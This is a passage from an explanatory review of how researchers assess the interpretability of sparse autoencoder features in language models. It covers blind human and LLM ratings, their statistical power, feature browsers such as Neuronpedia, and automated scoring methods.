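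Casper's complaint about cherry-picking is therefore justified for the demonstrations, including the steering, but less so for the comparison between features and neurons, which used random samples. Casper also criticized the paper for omitting earlier work on interpretability illusions, including the BERT study. The warning from that work applies directly to the top examples printed in the paper. The random examples one click away offer some protection against such illusions, but they do not test whether a feature keeps its meaning in a different dataset.

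Other commenters defended the study. One argued that it was valuable to learn whether the method works on large models, and that independent researchers could not have run that experiment. Another rejected the suggestion that Anthropic was to blame for claims by the investment firm a16z that researchers had solved interpretability, pointing out that the paper discusses the team's inability to evaluate the features. In the abstract of a version posted in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues say they "lack rigorous methods" for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Casper accepted that the team had been clear about what remained to be done, but argued that headline statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" still contributed to the misunderstanding. The selected examples support that statement only if it means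 that some features are interpretable, but a reader could easily take it to mean that most are.

Later comparisons supported Casper's demand for baselines. The online guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which showed that simpler methods often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders perform worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but work well for generating unexpected hypotheses.

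## Blind comparisons of sparse autoencoders

Researchers first used blind ratings of random features to show that SAE features are clearer than neurons. In 2024, several teams used the method to test whether features from their new SAE designs were as easy to understand as those from older designs. The usual measures of an SAE are how closely it reproduces the model's activity and how few features it needs for each input, but a design could improve on both while its features became harder to understand. The teams drew random features from each design, hid their origin and asked people to judge them, usually with a yes, maybe or no instead of the 14-point rubric that Bricken and colleagues had used. Most of these comparisons found no clear difference, which is only limited evidence that the features were equally easy to understand.

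### Gated and standard SAEs

Standard SAE training penalizes the total size of the feature activations to keep most of them at zero, but this also makes the features that should be active too weak. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that first determines which features are active, then separately estimates how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first step. Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs to reproduce a model's activity equally well.

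To check that this gain did not make features harder to interpret, the team ran a blind rating on two open language models. In Pythia-2.8B, they had trained both kinds of SAE at three sites in each of five layers, for a total of 30 SAEs. Five raters each judged one random feature from every SAE, or 150 features in all. In Gemma-7B, they used four layers, and seven raters judged 192 features, with one rater judging twice as many as each of the others. Raters saw the features in random order and were not told which SAE, site or layer each came from. They looked for an explanation of each feature, especially of its strongest activations, and marked the feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable.

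Raters knew which features came from Gemma's attention layers, because a debugging problem led them to judge those features in a separate batch. This did not reveal which design had produced each feature, so the lapse in blinding matters more for comparisons between sites than for the main result.

The researchers scored the three answers as 2, 1 and 0. They then paired each rating of a Gated feature with the same rater's rating of a standard feature from the same site, layer and model. If $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores in pair $i$, the estimate is the average difference over all 171 pairs:

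$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{171}\sum_{i=1}^{171}(g_i - b_i)$$

A strict rater tends to lower both scores in a pair, so differences in strictness largely cancel. Pairing the scores was a sensible precaution, because further tests gave weak evidence that the raters judged differently.

| Site of the SAE | Average advantage of Gated features | 90% confidence interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the neuron layers | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
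| Outputs of the attention layers | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to) | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |
| All sites | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | .060 |

An advantage of 0.13 would result if 13 in every 100 features moved up one step, for example from maybe to yes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated features were at least comparable in interpretability, but could not definitively be called more interpretable. The interval supports that wording because it suggests that Gated features are unlikely to be worse overall. An advantage of a quarter of a point also fits the data, so the interval does not show that the two designs are equal.

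The overall figure may also combine sites that differ, since nearly all of the advantage came from the neuron layers. That result would remain significant after correcting for the three sites tested, but the correction doesn't cover the team's further breakdowns by layer and by rater. A separate test for differences between sites only just reached significance (p = .047). Replicating the comparison on the neuron layers would be more useful than averaging over all three sites again.

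Raters focused on the strongest activations, so they may have missed another difference between standard and Gated SAEs. A standard SAE has no separate threshold for switching a feature on, so slight interference from other concepts can weakly activate a feature. The researchers hoped that Gated SAEs would have less of this noise. If they do, the improvement would appear among the weak activations, which raters had less reason to examine.

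### JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs

In July 2024 an overlapping team repeated the exercise with more designs. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$. If $z$ is the feature's raw response to an input, the activation in a standard SAE and in a JumpReLU SAE is

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

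A weak response therefore becomes zero, and a strong one passes through unchanged. The team compared this design with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest responses for each input.

The human study used 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering the three designs, three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE in random order, which produced 405 ratings, or 135 per design. This time the raters saw examples from the full activation range and answered yes, maybe or no to whether each feature responded mostly to one thing. The proportions of each answer were similar for all three designs.

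This corrected the earlier study's focus on strong activations, but the comparison no longer included a standard SAE. All three designs have a mechanism that removes weak responses, and a Gated SAE in its usual form is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE trained differently, so one would expect similar ratings. The ratings don't show whether such mechanisms make weak activations clearer than they are in a standard SAE.

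Random sampling also missed a difference that the researchers had already found by other means. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be less interpretable. Such features make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, so a sample of 405 would probably include none. But if a dictionary had 75 of them, at least seven would be active on an average token, and the team had chosen SAEs with only about 20 to 150 features active at a time. Sampling all features with equal probability represents the dictionary well, but it can miss features that someone reading the model's activity would see constantly.

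### Why similar ratings are weak evidence of equality

The size of the sample limits what a comparison can detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference $\delta$ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a paired study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

pairs, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The width of the interval in the Gated comparison implies that $s$ was about 1.03. If the true advantage were exactly the estimated 0.13, a study with 171 pairs would reach significance only about half the time. An 80% chance would take about 390 pairs, or 780 features. At the pace of the SoLU raters, that is 13 to 26 hours of work.

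If raters in the JumpReLU comparison accepted about half of the features from each design, then with 135 ratings per design, the difference between two designs would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. One design could therefore be noticeably better without the ratings showing it. The same paper's automated scores, which covered 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, did show a small improvement from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs. Automated scores measure something slightly different, but a sample hundreds of times larger can also detect differences that a few hundred human ratings cannot.

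Inconsistent raters make designs look more alike than they are. Suppose that a share $p$ of a design's features is truly interpretable and that raters give the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whichever way the truth lies. The share they mark as interpretable is then

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

and any difference between two designs shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. With an error rate of 13%, which Oikarinen and colleagues found among paid raters of images, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.4.

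To estimate how consistent raters are, a study needs at least two people to judge the same feature independently. None of the 2024 studies described here reports such a figure. There is a reason to avoid the overlap. If a study collects $N$ ratings in total, with $k$ people judging each feature, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ measures how much features really differ and $\sigma_e^2$ how much ratings of the same feature vary. The variance is lowest when $k = 1$, so spending every rating on a new feature gives the most precise average. The cost is that nobody learns whether a second person would have agreed. Having two people rate a tenth of the features would sacrifice little precision and give a rough answer.

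A comparison is more convincing when it includes something that raters should score lower, such as the neurons in Anthropic's 2023 study. The Gated and JumpReLU ratings included no such condition. Similar scores could therefore mean that the designs are equally good, or that a three-option rating after a short inspection is too coarse to show a difference.

To claim that two designs are equal, researchers can decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The overall Gated result would pass with a margin of 0.3 points in either direction but fail with a margin of 0.2, even though the difference is "not significant".

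### Weaker and stronger forms of blinding

Some studies from the same period rated random features with fewer safeguards. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) wanted to show that SAEs work on attention layers, which move information between tokens. They drew 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs, leaving out dead features as Bricken and colleagues had. Two authors inspected the features together, using the top 20 examples and random examples from lower activation ranges. They aimed for a high standard, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones.

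In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, the share of interpretable features ranged from 60% to 97% across layers and averaged 80%. Kissane and colleagues published a 95% confidence interval for each layer, which many papers omit. The interval is 41–77% for the layer with the lowest share and 83–99.9% for a layer with 97%, so the gap between these two layers is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven of the other layers scored between 70% and 87%, and samples of 30 features per layer are too small to rank them. Treating all 360 features as one sample gives a much narrower interval for the average, about 76–84%.

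These intervals account only for chance in which features were sampled. The two raters had an interest in the result, and they could not be blinded to condition because the study had only one. They reached each verdict jointly, so they may have caught some of each other's mistakes, but their agreement cannot be measured. They acknowledge that they may have been overconfident about some features and may have missed abstract patterns in others. Readers can do some checking of their own because the team put its displays for 30 random features per layer of GPT-2 Small online.

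Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used stricter blinding in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, rather than to reproduce activity at a single point. The researchers shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, and judged all 100 before looking up which model each came from.

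| Verdict | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of feature are about equally interpretable, and suggested that using transcoders involves no loss of interpretability. Raters judged 82% of the transcoder features and 76% of the SAE features interpretable, but with 50 features of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in the SAE's favour to 22 in the transcoder's. The raters also saw only top examples, so the test has the same weakness as the BERT and SoLU ratings.

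The difference was larger within the "interpretable" category. Dunefsky and colleagues noted that 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with only 6 of the 41 transcoder features. Without these, the counts are 22 and 35, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Single-token features are easy to interpret but reveal little about how a model uses context. In a yes-or-no rating, they count as much as features for complex ideas, so two designs can earn similar scores with quite different dictionaries.

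The same paper also describes a less common kind of blinding, which hides the examples instead of the method. The researchers picked random transcoder features in GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what each one responded to without reading any text that activated it. They could use the model's weights, the activations of other features and the positions of tokens, but not the tokens themselves. They were concerned about confirmation bias, because someone who has already seen a feature's top examples may look only for evidence that fits them and ignore misleading results from the method being tested.

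In the case they describe most fully, the researchers began with one position where a feature was strongly active and traced which earlier features contributed to it. The contributing features at that position pointed to a semicolon, and those at earlier positions pointed to a year, a surname and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature responded to semicolons between academic citations in brackets, then looked at the top examples and found citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

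This prediction could have failed, as in the experiments with image networks, and the features were chosen at random. It is much stronger evidence per feature than a rating. However, there are few such cases. The paper gives the total as nine in one place and eight in another, and the citation feature is the one chosen for detailed presentation. In six cases the researchers also banned information about which first-layer features were active on the text, because those features often respond to a single token and so nearly reveal the text. The final check again relied on top examples.

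### Features chosen by circuit analysis

A circuit is the part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers who study circuits usually start from the behaviour and display the features that contribute most to it. Although they choose these features for their effects and not their clarity, ratings collected by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits* show how much the selection can matter.

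Their method estimates what would happen to the model's output if a feature's activation changed. If $m(x)$ is a score for the output on text $x$, such as how much the model prefers "is" to "are", the effect of a feature with activation $a$ is

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')) - m(x)$$

where $a'$ is the feature's activation on a contrasting text, or zero if there is none, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value by force. They applied this to Pythia-70M on two tasks. One was to make a verb agree with its subject across an intervening clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The other was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, using a classifier that had also picked up on gender.

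People then used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate the interpretability of random items and of the 30 items with the largest effects on each task. For each item, they saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it, and passages with its activations highlighted.

| How the researchers chose the items | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
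| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 largest effects on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 largest effects on the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features from the profession circuit scored almost 29 points higher than random features from the same dictionaries. A reader who saw only that circuit would greatly overestimate how interpretable a typical feature is, even though nobody had picked the features for being easy to interpret. The neurons did not show this pattern, so a large effect on the output does not by itself make something easy to interpret.

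One likely reason is the choice of task. Many features in the profession circuit respond to gendered pronouns and names, which are easy to recognize. The agreement circuit depends more on grammar, and Marks and colleagues noticed that annotators often described a feature by topic and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The agreement circuit's score of 62.3 may therefore be too low. How often features are active may also matter. A feature enters a circuit only if it responds to the task's text, whereas a uniform random draw can include very rare features, which Bricken and colleagues found to be mostly uninterpretable.

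The paper reports the averages without margins of error. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points and each group contained 30 features, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The gap for the profession circuit would exceed that margin, but the 9.5-point gap for the agreement circuit would not. The paper calls the annotators crowdworkers, but they came from an online channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The researchers acknowledge that people from the general public would probably have given more varied answers. The description of the procedure does not mention blinding.

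Whether circuit features alone are enough evidence depends on what a paper claims. Marks and colleagues used their profession circuit to let a person remove the features related to gender, which made the classifier rely less on gender. That use depends on how clear the circuit's own features are. Claiming that the dictionary is interpretable, or that the next circuit will be as easy to read, also requires a random sample. The two circuits here differ by 19 points, though they come from the same model and dictionaries.

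### Language models as blind raters

By 2026 some researchers were using language models as raters, since they don't tire and have no personal stake in a design. In July 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) used two of them to test a way of making SAEs smaller. In a standard SAE for Pythia-70M, each feature's direction consists of 512 numbers. An Expander SAE allows only $d$ of these numbers to be nonzero, in positions fixed at random before training. With $d = 200$ the SAE stores 2.6 times fewer learned values for these directions, and with $d = 7$, 73 times fewer.

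The blind test used 25 features from each of three SAEs. Mendoza-Smith divided each SAE's features into quarters by how often they were active and sampled from all four, so that no design could benefit from a chance excess of rare or common features. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, saw the 15 top examples for each feature, identified only by an anonymous number. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the examples fitted a single theme, and either proposed a short label or answered that there was no clear concept.

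| SAE | Average coherence (1–5) | 95% confidence interval | Features given a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 | 100% |
| Expander, $d = 200$ | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 | 96% |
| Expander, $d = 7$ | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 | 84% |

The paper accurately describes the first two designs as "statistically indistinguishable", but there could still be a sizeable difference between them. From the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points in favour of the standard SAE to 0.66 in favour of the Expander. The smallest SAE scored 0.76 below the standard one, which the paper treats as a real loss in quality. The Expander with $d = 200$ could be worse than the standard SAE by half that amount without the test detecting it.

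The smallest SAE scored clearly lower, which shows that the judges could detect a large difference in quality. The Gated and JumpReLU ratings had no such low-scoring condition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows why one is needed. Its random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. When a measure separates trained SAEs from random baselines so poorly, similar scores for two trained designs mean very little.

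Unlike the human studies, this one reports agreement between raters. The two judges' average scores for the 75 features had a rank correlation of 0.74. By the usual formula for combining two judges, $2r/(1+r)$, their joint score would have a reliability of about 0.85, which is good for a subjective rating. But a rank correlation measures only how similarly the judges ordered the features, so it would be the same if one judge had scored every feature a full point higher.

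Agreement is also weaker evidence when judges are likely to make the same mistakes. Both judges are models trained on large collections of similar text, and both saw the same top examples. If those examples share a theme by accident, as they did for random directions in BERT, both judges will probably find it. The judges also seem to have been somewhat generous in labeling, since they named a concept for every feature of the standard SAE and for 84% of the features in the SAE whose examples they found least coherent. Including a few sets of random sentences under the same anonymous numbering would have shown how often they name a concept when there is none.

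Small samples are harder to justify with automated judges than with people. Mendoza-Smith asked each judge about each feature three times, at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the repeats added little information. With the same 450 requests, the judges could each have rated 75 features per design once instead of 25 features three times, which would have narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. The study would have needed about 160 features per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two designs.

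## Public databases of features

Readers of a blind rating have to trust someone else's sampling and judgement. Feature browsers reduce that dependence by letting readers inspect features themselves. How much they help depends largely on what the site shows first and whether visitors can test a feature on their own inputs.

### The main browsers

OpenAI's *Microscope*, an early browser, opened in April 2020. It covered every significant neuron in eight or nine well-known vision models (the announcement gives both numbers) and gave each neuron its own link. OpenAI wanted readers to be able to check claims, such as that one InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. Readers could open all three neurons. Few would have done this without the site, since visualizing whole networks can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. According to Synced's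 *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020), the site showed synthetic images, photographs from a dataset, and tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as a pattern gradually changes.

In 2023 OpenAI published a browser for the neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The software developer Simon Willison describes how it worked in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of what each neuron responds to, a program grouped similar descriptions, and GPT-4 then named the groups. Someone who browsed by group therefore relied on GPT-4 twice before seeing any text that activated a neuron.

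Anthropic's browser from the same year covers all the features in the 90 dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, as well as the model's neurons. Each page shows examples from 11 activation intervals, the tokens that the feature makes more likely, and how removing the feature changes the model's predictions. Another view lists every feature active on each token of 25 texts.

The Claude 3 Sonnet study shows only top examples unless readers click through to see others. Templeton and colleagues took the text from public datasets that contain none of the chat data used to fine-tune Claude, and they warn that the examples may not clearly show features specific to chat. They omitted the link for one general harm-related feature because its examples were too unpleasant. OpenAI released a similar viewer for its own sparse autoencoders in 2024. Willison reports that its home page highlighted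 interesting features and had a button for jumping to a random one. The viewer offered only 65,536 features and showed their activations on public text instead of OpenAI's training data.

Neuronpedia hosts features from many research groups. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023, and it began by collecting volunteers' descriptions of neurons. Lin and Bloom (2024) relaunched it in *Announcing Neuronpedia* as a platform for sparse autoencoders, starting with about 300,000 features from GPT-2 Small. By late November 2026 visitors could search more than 50 million features, including those from Google DeepMind's two large releases, Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. The site also hosts the transcoders of Dunefsky and Chlenski, so readers can examine more of those features than the 50 in the blind comparison. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists a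 further 8.6 million neurons.

Neuronpedia also has the clearest current status of these browsers. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site became open source in March 2025, with four terabytes of data, and was still adding tools in October 2026. Users can export activations and descriptions for others to host, so the data could remain available if the site closed. Anthropic's 2023 paper still links to its browser, and the May 2026 version of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper by Templeton and colleagues still directs readers to the linked examples. It is unclear whether OpenAI's three browsers remain online. Someone else has built a small replacement for part of Microscope. Its pages, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, show one synthetic image and the ten ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate an InceptionV1 neuron, but none that activate it more weakly.

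### Repeating Anthropic's rating

Bricken and colleagues invited readers to sort their features by "random" and repeat the rating, so a reader could test the published medians of 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

1. Before opening the browser, decide how many features to judge, say 30, and copy the rubric from the paper's appendix.
2. Open the main dictionary, which the paper calls A/1, sort it by "random", and take features in the order they appear. Pass over only those that the paper excluded as dead or extremely rare, and count them. If the list includes all 4,096 features, about one in nine will be of this kind.
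3. Read examples from every interval of a feature and write down an interpretation. Then pick one of the 11 intervals at random and score it. The paper numbers the intervals from the strongest, so interval 5 is at about half the strength of interval 0.
4. Do the same for 30 neurons, preferably after a colleague has mixed them with the features and removed the names.

If the median is 12, at least half of all feature intervals score 12 or more, and a reader should find about 15 or more of them among the 30. With a true share of one half, the chance of finding ten or fewer is

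$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{30}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.049$$

so a count that low would be reasonable evidence against the published figure. It could also mean that the reader is stricter than Jermyn was. The neurons help to distinguish these explanations, because features should still score far above neurons with a strict rater. At five minutes for each feature or neuron, the whole check would take five hours.

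The view of 25 texts allows two checks that this procedure omits. A reader can look for places where the concept is present but the feature is inactive, and see which other features are active there. A reader can also pick tokens at random and examine the features active on them, which brings in frequently active features that a uniform draw of features can miss.

### What readers have found

Published findings that began with a check in a feature browser are hard to find. OpenAI says quick browsing in Microscope, its feature browser, was essential to discovering high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Microscope cut the time to explore neurons from minutes to seconds, and nobody had been looking for these detectors. But the discovery came from the research group that made the browser, and it is an existence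 proof, which requires only one good case.

The most interesting feature Willison found in OpenAI's 2024 viewer seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty. These may share a theme, such as reporting to an authority, or the feature may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts. The feature probably would not have appeared in a gallery of clear examples.

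The best-documented outside audit used a list in the appendix to the Claude 3 Sonnet paper instead of a browser. The list contains features that might be relevant to safety, some from a dictionary of about 1 million features and others from one of 34 million. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* used it to check whether sparse autoencoders consistently find the same important features. For each of the 22 features listed from the smaller dictionary, it looked for a related one among those listed from the larger dictionary, and found seven matches.

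| Feature in the smaller dictionary | Match in the larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Villainous plots to take over the world | Desire to seize power |
| People planning terrorist attacks | Bomb-making and terrorist tactics |
| Making weapons or drugs | Making drugs |
| Risk of terrorism and other attacks | Terrorists or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction |
| Criminal behavior | Violence, illegality and other offensive content |
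| Biological weapons and warfare | Biological weapons and viruses |
| Seeming harmless but being dangerous | Fooling or deceiving others |

The 15 features without a match included ones for phishing, betrayal, spying, political revolution and the steps for building a nuclear weapon. The critic concluded that the method does not find a consistent set of features. Even if Claude had one feature that would solve the alignment problem, whether an autoencoder found it might depend on the random starting point of its training.

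A commenter replied that the lists were not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that the larger dictionary contained counterparts for at least some of the missing features. Readers could not test this without Anthropic's help, because it required searching the full dictionary. The critic accepted that the lists might be incomplete but asked how the researchers had found the features on them. According to the paper, they searched mainly with prompts on chosen topics. A feature may therefore be missing from the lists only because nobody searched the larger dictionary for that topic, or because the team left the result off. If all 22 features had counterparts and the team had listed a third of them, the critic would still have found about seven.

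The count also depends on how strictly the descriptions, most of which Claude wrote, are matched. A lenient reader might pair phishing with the larger dictionary's feature for scam and spam emails, while the match between criminal behavior and offensive content might be rejected under a stricter reading. A broad feature in a smaller dictionary can also become several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the largest, so a search for one equivalent could miss a concept that the larger dictionary covers in more detail.

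The paper's own test of coverage began with a fixed list of concepts. For each one, the researchers gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five most active features, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could name them all. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the text reached roughly

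$$\text{frequency} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features and the smallest about 1 million, so the largest should capture concepts about 12 times rarer. By this rule, most of the 15 missing features should have had counterparts. But the rule comes from concrete concepts with one-word names and may not apply to concepts like betrayal or hidden meanings. The audit could compare only two selected lists, not the dictionaries behind them, so the critic's question remains open.

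### Top examples and machine-written labels

Feature browsers can repeat the selection that readers hope to avoid by using them. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, describes a standard page with top activations, statistics and often a short label. When Lin added an early set of GPT-2 features, the list for each layer was sorted by top activation. A visitor who starts at the top of such a list and reads the top examples sees the features with the highest peak activations, and sees each one on the text that activates it most strongly.

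The labels often come from the same examples. For many features on Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the label after seeing the top activations. One of the site's own labelling methods, *np_max-act*, gives the model the most strongly activating tokens with 24 tokens of text around each peak. A visitor therefore can't tell from the label and examples whether the feature also activates weakly on unrelated text. A second model scores some of the labels for accuracy, but visitors may see only the label.

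Readers can check a feature's label against the tokens that the feature makes more likely. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini describes one feature from Llama 3.1 8B as responding to "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". But the tokens it makes most likely include "typical", "example" and "sample", and words for "example" in Chinese and Turkish. This suggests that the feature is for introducing examples, and its strongest responses may happen to come from software documentation. The label could still be right about the text that activates the feature, since a feature can respond to one thing and predict another. A reader could test this by checking whether the feature also activates on text that introduces examples about cooking or law.

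The text used for a page also affects what visitors see. The Llama page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A Gemma Scope 2 page draws on 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million. A feature active on one token in a million would be active about three times in the Llama collection and 122 times in the Gemma one. The Gemma text comes from chatbot conversations, however, and the BERT study showed how much a neuron's apparent meaning can change between datasets.

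Browsers of this size need machine-written labels, which have become cheap. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features automatically would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama 3.1 rate, labelling 50 million features would cost about $43,000.

### Search and closed models

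Search leads visitors to features that match what they already have in mind, so a page of good results, like a gallery, does not show what the typical feature is like. Neuronpedia users can also star features and share lists of favourites. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, published a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features and suggested searching it to see whether a given feature is present. Such a search matches words in labels written by a model, so it can miss a feature that is described badly or in other terms, and an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the feature is absent.

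Running new text through a feature is a better test. Lin and Bloom added this option to Neuronpedia because top examples "can be misleading". They demonstrated it on a feature that seemed to concern Star Wars by entering a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature responded to the names. This result supports the label, but the test could hardly have shown that the label was too broad or too narrow. A harder test would include passages about Star Wars without famous names, to check sensitivity, and passages about other science fiction, to check specificity.

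Such tests require a model that the public can run. Claude 3 Sonnet is closed, so visitors to its feature pages can read only the text that Anthropic chose to process. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposed checking the bridge feature by finding every occurrence of "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and plotting the feature's activation on each. Someone with access to the model could do this easily, but the critic had to ask Anthropic. For closed models, a browser mainly lets readers check specificity.

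### A random selection without a procedure

Bloom also helped write *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features*, an April Fools' joke from 2024. The post presents a supposedly "researcher-independent" sample that includes features for events predicted by *The Simpsons*, for Neel Nanda, and for criticism of criticism of criticism of effective altruism. In one case the authors report that GPT-4 confirmed their interpretation. They don't explain how they drew the sample, and they say they "knew" they "had to include" the Nanda feature when they came across it.

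The joke works because "randomly selected" describes a procedure, and readers cannot recognize the result of that procedure by looking at it. Even a real random draw can mislead if the author may repeat it. Suppose that half of a dictionary's features are interpretable and an author draws ten at a time until at least eight look clear. Each attempt succeeds with probability

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{56}{1024} \approx 5.5\%$$

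so the author would need about 18 attempts on average. With a random-feature button, that could take an afternoon. Every feature in the final set would have come from a random draw, but the set would make the dictionary look at least 80% interpretable.

To rule out hand-picking, an author can specify the dictionary, the features eligible for the draw and the sample size, then publish the index number of every feature drawn, including the obscure ones. On Neuronpedia, each feature's address contains its index, so readers could open the same pages. Publishing the seed, the number that determines a computer's random draw, lets others reproduce the sample. The author has to commit to the seed before looking at any features, because publishing it afterward does not prevent trying several seeds and reporting the most favorable sample. A simpler rule is to take the first 30 features in the dictionary,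 as long as their numbering is unrelated to how clear they are.

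## Automated scores and controls with untrained networks

A language model can read every feature in a dictionary, so researchers don't have to choose a sample to read by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the paper behind OpenAI's GPT-2 browser. GPT-4 described what a neuron responds to, and then a model given only that description predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The neuron's automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

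Later methods made scoring cheap enough for very large dictionaries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had the scoring model answer yes-or-no questions instead of predicting exact activations. In a test called fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in a passage, and a language model uses the feature's description to judge whether the right tokens are marked. They estimate that fuzzing 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B costs $676, while the original test costs between $3,600 and $18,700. At the fuzzing rate, scoring the roughly 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $81,000.

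Only features that activate on the chosen text can be scored. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a model with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 15% never activated and another 15% activated at most 200 times. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never activated. Some features that seem dead therefore activate on text that the dataset lacks.

### Choosing the test text

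Researchers who score every feature must still choose which inputs to use for writing each description and for testing it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied OpenAI's procedure to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues, and later Paulo and colleagues, changed the mix of examples.

| Study | Text for writing the description | Text for testing it |
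|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Top examples | Top examples and random text |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Five top examples | Five other top examples and five random passages |
| Bricken and colleagues | 49 snippets: 10 from the top interval, 24 from lower ones, 5 random, 10 with the feature's top tokens in other contexts | 60 snippets: 6 from the top interval, 24 from lower ones, 10 random, 20 with the top tokens in other contexts |
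| Paulo and colleagues | 40 activating passages, chosen in several ways | 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activations, and 100 that do not activate the feature |

*Automated Interpretability*, Bau Lab's overview of the method, explains that random text alone makes a difficult test because neurons are rarely active on it. Adding top-activating examples solves this but brings back the problem of looking only at extremes. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a sparse feature, the mixture mostly tests whether a model can tell large activations from zero. A label that fits only the strongest activations can therefore still score highly.

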